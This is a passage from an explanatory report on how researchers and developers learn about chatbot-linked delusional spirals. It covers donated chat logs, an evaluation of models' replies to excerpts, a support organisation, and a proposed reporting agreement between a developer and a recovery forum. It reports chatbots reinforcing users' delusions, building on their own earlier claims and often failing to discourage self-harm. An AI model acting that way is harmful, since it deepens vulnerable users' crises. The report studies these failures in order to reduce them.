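The researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion, so the study can't measure how many chatbot users develop delusions. Participants also had to have used English and kept their logs, and they or a relative had to be willing to share them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't measure how often people have similar conversations and come to no harm.

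Developers do have such conversations in their logs. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Borderline cases could help researchers work out what distinguishes a strange but harmless conversation from the start of a crisis.

### What chat logs add to posts

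Researchers can use chat logs to study who influenced whom, because logs preserve the order of messages, while forum posts describe a conversation after it is over, usually from memory. *The Dynamics of Delusion* analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people, recruited in much the same way. In its statistical model, each delusional message raises the chance that later messages will be delusional too, and the effect fades with every turn.

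The model fitted the logs much better when influence ran both ways than when it ran only from the user to the chatbot. A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, with a half-life of 0.46 turns. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but faded more slowly, with a half-life of 0.81 turns. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages lasted longest (2.52 turns) and accumulated the most. If the model is right, a developer might interrupt a spiral by stopping the chatbot from building on its own earlier claims. But the order of messages doesn't prove cause, since something else, such as a week without sleep, could make a user more delusional whatever the chatbot wrote.

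Donated logs can also be used to test newer models. For *DelusionEval*, researchers gave other models 589 excerpts from 18 people's logs and scored the replies. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25% in the original conversations. Part of the improvement comes from the researchers deliberately choosing bad conversations. GPT-4o also did better when they ran it again, with 50.3% of its replies delusional, compared with 86.2% in the originals.

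When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the models' rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A forum post could hardly have revealed this effect. But the longer excerpts also contained more personal detail than the team could reliably remove. The main test therefore uses at most 20 messages, and the researchers did not release the longer versions, even though these are the most useful for finding failures in long conversations.

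Chat logs leave out much of what happens away from the screen. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through a delusional spiral. Participants often started with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role play or grand theories. Some lost sleep or money, damaged relationships, or tried to patent what they had made with the chatbot. To judge how serious a failure was, a developer needs to hear from the person as well as read the log.

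### The Human Line Project

Organisations such as the Human Line Project can act as intermediaries between vulnerable people and those who want their data. Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, founded the project in March 2025, when a relative who believed that his chatbot was sentient spent three weeks in a psychiatric hospital. In *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, Patriquin (2025) reports that Brisson and his vice-president, Benjamin Dorey, put in $65,000 of their savings and expected to spend another $350,000 over the following year. By November 2025 the project had about 15 employees and volunteers. Brooks was its first employee and oversees the moderators.

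Its support group has about 200 members, according to Michigan Public, while CBS News reports more than 300 across that group and one for friends and relatives. Members talk in text channels and on weekly audio calls. The group does not offer therapy, though moderators and members told Futurism that it had kept several people from breaking down. Members want different things from the group. People who have just come out of a spiral sometimes still speak of their chatbot with reverence, which can upset someone whose marriage ended over one.

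Staff and volunteers search Reddit and other forums for stories of harm and send questionnaires to the people who posted them. They had documented more than 240 cases by November 2025. The sample depends partly on which posts they noticed. The questions also affect the answers. For example, the form for relatives asks directly about belief in AI consciousness, the most common theme among the delusions.

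The project sent King's College London the accounts used in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, helped Stanford obtain chat logs and was working with a researcher at Princeton. It also referred Brooks to the Tech Justice Law Project, one of two organisations that filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025.

The project is independent of AI companies but not neutral, since it aims to force them to change their products. Brisson is also a co-author of the King's College study, although the university's researchers coded the accounts without him. OpenAI and Google, meanwhile, gave Moore's team free computing credits, and two of the King's College researchers had OpenAI funding for other work. None of this discredits the findings, but members should know about such ties before they share their chats.

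The King's College researchers received no contact information and could use the accounts only for that non-commercial study. The project received no fee, and nobody's pay depended on what the accounts contained or what the study found. A developer could copy most of these terms, but it would need new permission to use accounts to improve a product.

### Five ways to take part

Members can contribute through data donation, anonymous forms, agreements with moderators, paid panels or an independent intermediary such as the Human Line Project. The ratings in the table are judgements rather than measurements.

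| Form | Speed | Reach | Burden on members | Independence from the developer | Members' control over use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data donation | Weeks or months | Few people, in great detail | High, because they must find and reread painful chats | High if outside researchers hold the logs | High until researchers publish or share the data |
| Anonymous form | Hours or days | Potentially everyone who uses the product | Low | Low if the developer runs it | Low, unless each report has a withdrawal code |
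| Agreement with moderators | Days, once in place | Active members of one forum | Low for members, high for moderators | Moderate | Moderate, because moderators can't speak for everyone |
| Paid panel | Weeks to set up, then days | Perhaps a dozen people | Moderate, with pay | Low if the developer chooses and pays members | High |
| Independent intermediary | Weeks | Several forums and people outside them | Moderate | High, though it may have aims of its own | Depends on its contract |

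A reporting form is the natural first step for urgent failures, but developers shouldn't expect it to replace other sources. It may attract as few reports as WEB-RADR's app did, and many people will never find it or will be too unwell to fill it in.

Panels are poor at finding rare failures. If a failure affects 1% of at-risk users, a panel of 12 has an 11% chance of including anyone who has experienced it (1 − 0.99¹²). Panels are better at judging a proposed fix. People in recovery from an eating disorder could tell a developer that a new warning sounds like a reprimand, which a test score probably wouldn't show. The developer should show panel members rewritten examples instead of the original harmful replies, and pay them in full if they stop early.

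An intermediary is most useful when members distrust the developer, or when a report might lead to a lawsuit. It should keep legal referrals separate from product reports. Otherwise, a person who only wants a fault fixed may worry about becoming a witness, and the developer's lawyers may tell safety staff not to reply.

### An agreement between a developer and a forum

The recovery forum where the woman posted about calorie numbers could try the following agreement with the chatbot's developer for six months. Privacy law and the platform's rules would still apply.

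| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permission | Members vote on whether to take part. If they agree, the developer receives only reports whose writers have said yes to that use. Moderators remove identifying details first, and the developer does not collect other posts, match reports to accounts, or use them for training, marketing or enforcement. |
| Payment | The developer pays a fixed fee for moderators' time, whatever they send. Members who donate chats or test fixes receive an hourly rate. |
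| Withdrawal | Each report has a code. A member can use it to withdraw without giving a reason, and the developer deletes the report and any donated chat within 14 days. |
| Feedback | The developer acknowledges each report within three working days. Within 30 days, it tells the forum whether it reproduced the failure and what it changed, or why it changed nothing. |
| Publication | Both sides may publish general findings. The forum has 14 days to correct errors and remove identifying details from the developer's drafts, but can't alter the conclusions. |

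Both the vote and individual permission matter, because neither moderators nor a majority can consent on everyone's behalf. The developer will miss people who vote no or never send anything. Forums that encourage starvation or suicide are unlikely to sign, so the developer would still need to read some of their public posts to find dangerous failures.

A fixed fee gives moderators no reason to send more reports or exaggerate them. Paying two moderators $40 an hour for four hours a week each would cost about $16,600 a year. The money should go through a nonprofit that publishes its accounts, so members can see how much the forum receives from the company they are criticising.

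Members need to know the limits of withdrawal before they agree. A developer can delete a member's report, but it can't remove the report's influence on a safeguard it has already repaired or recall published totals. Synthetic test conversations would also remain, as long as they contain nothing from the member's chats.

The agreement also needs to require the developer to tell the moderators and offer a replacement before closing a workaround that members use to protect themselves or keep support. If the workaround produces dangerous content, the developer can close it at once and explain afterwards. Members have less reason to hide problems when they see that reporting them leads to better safeguards.

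The agreement leaves members free to criticise the developer, complain to a regulator or sue. Either side can end it with a week's notice, after which the developer deletes the reports it still holds. If the developer breaks a term, the moderators can end the agreement the same day and tell members why.
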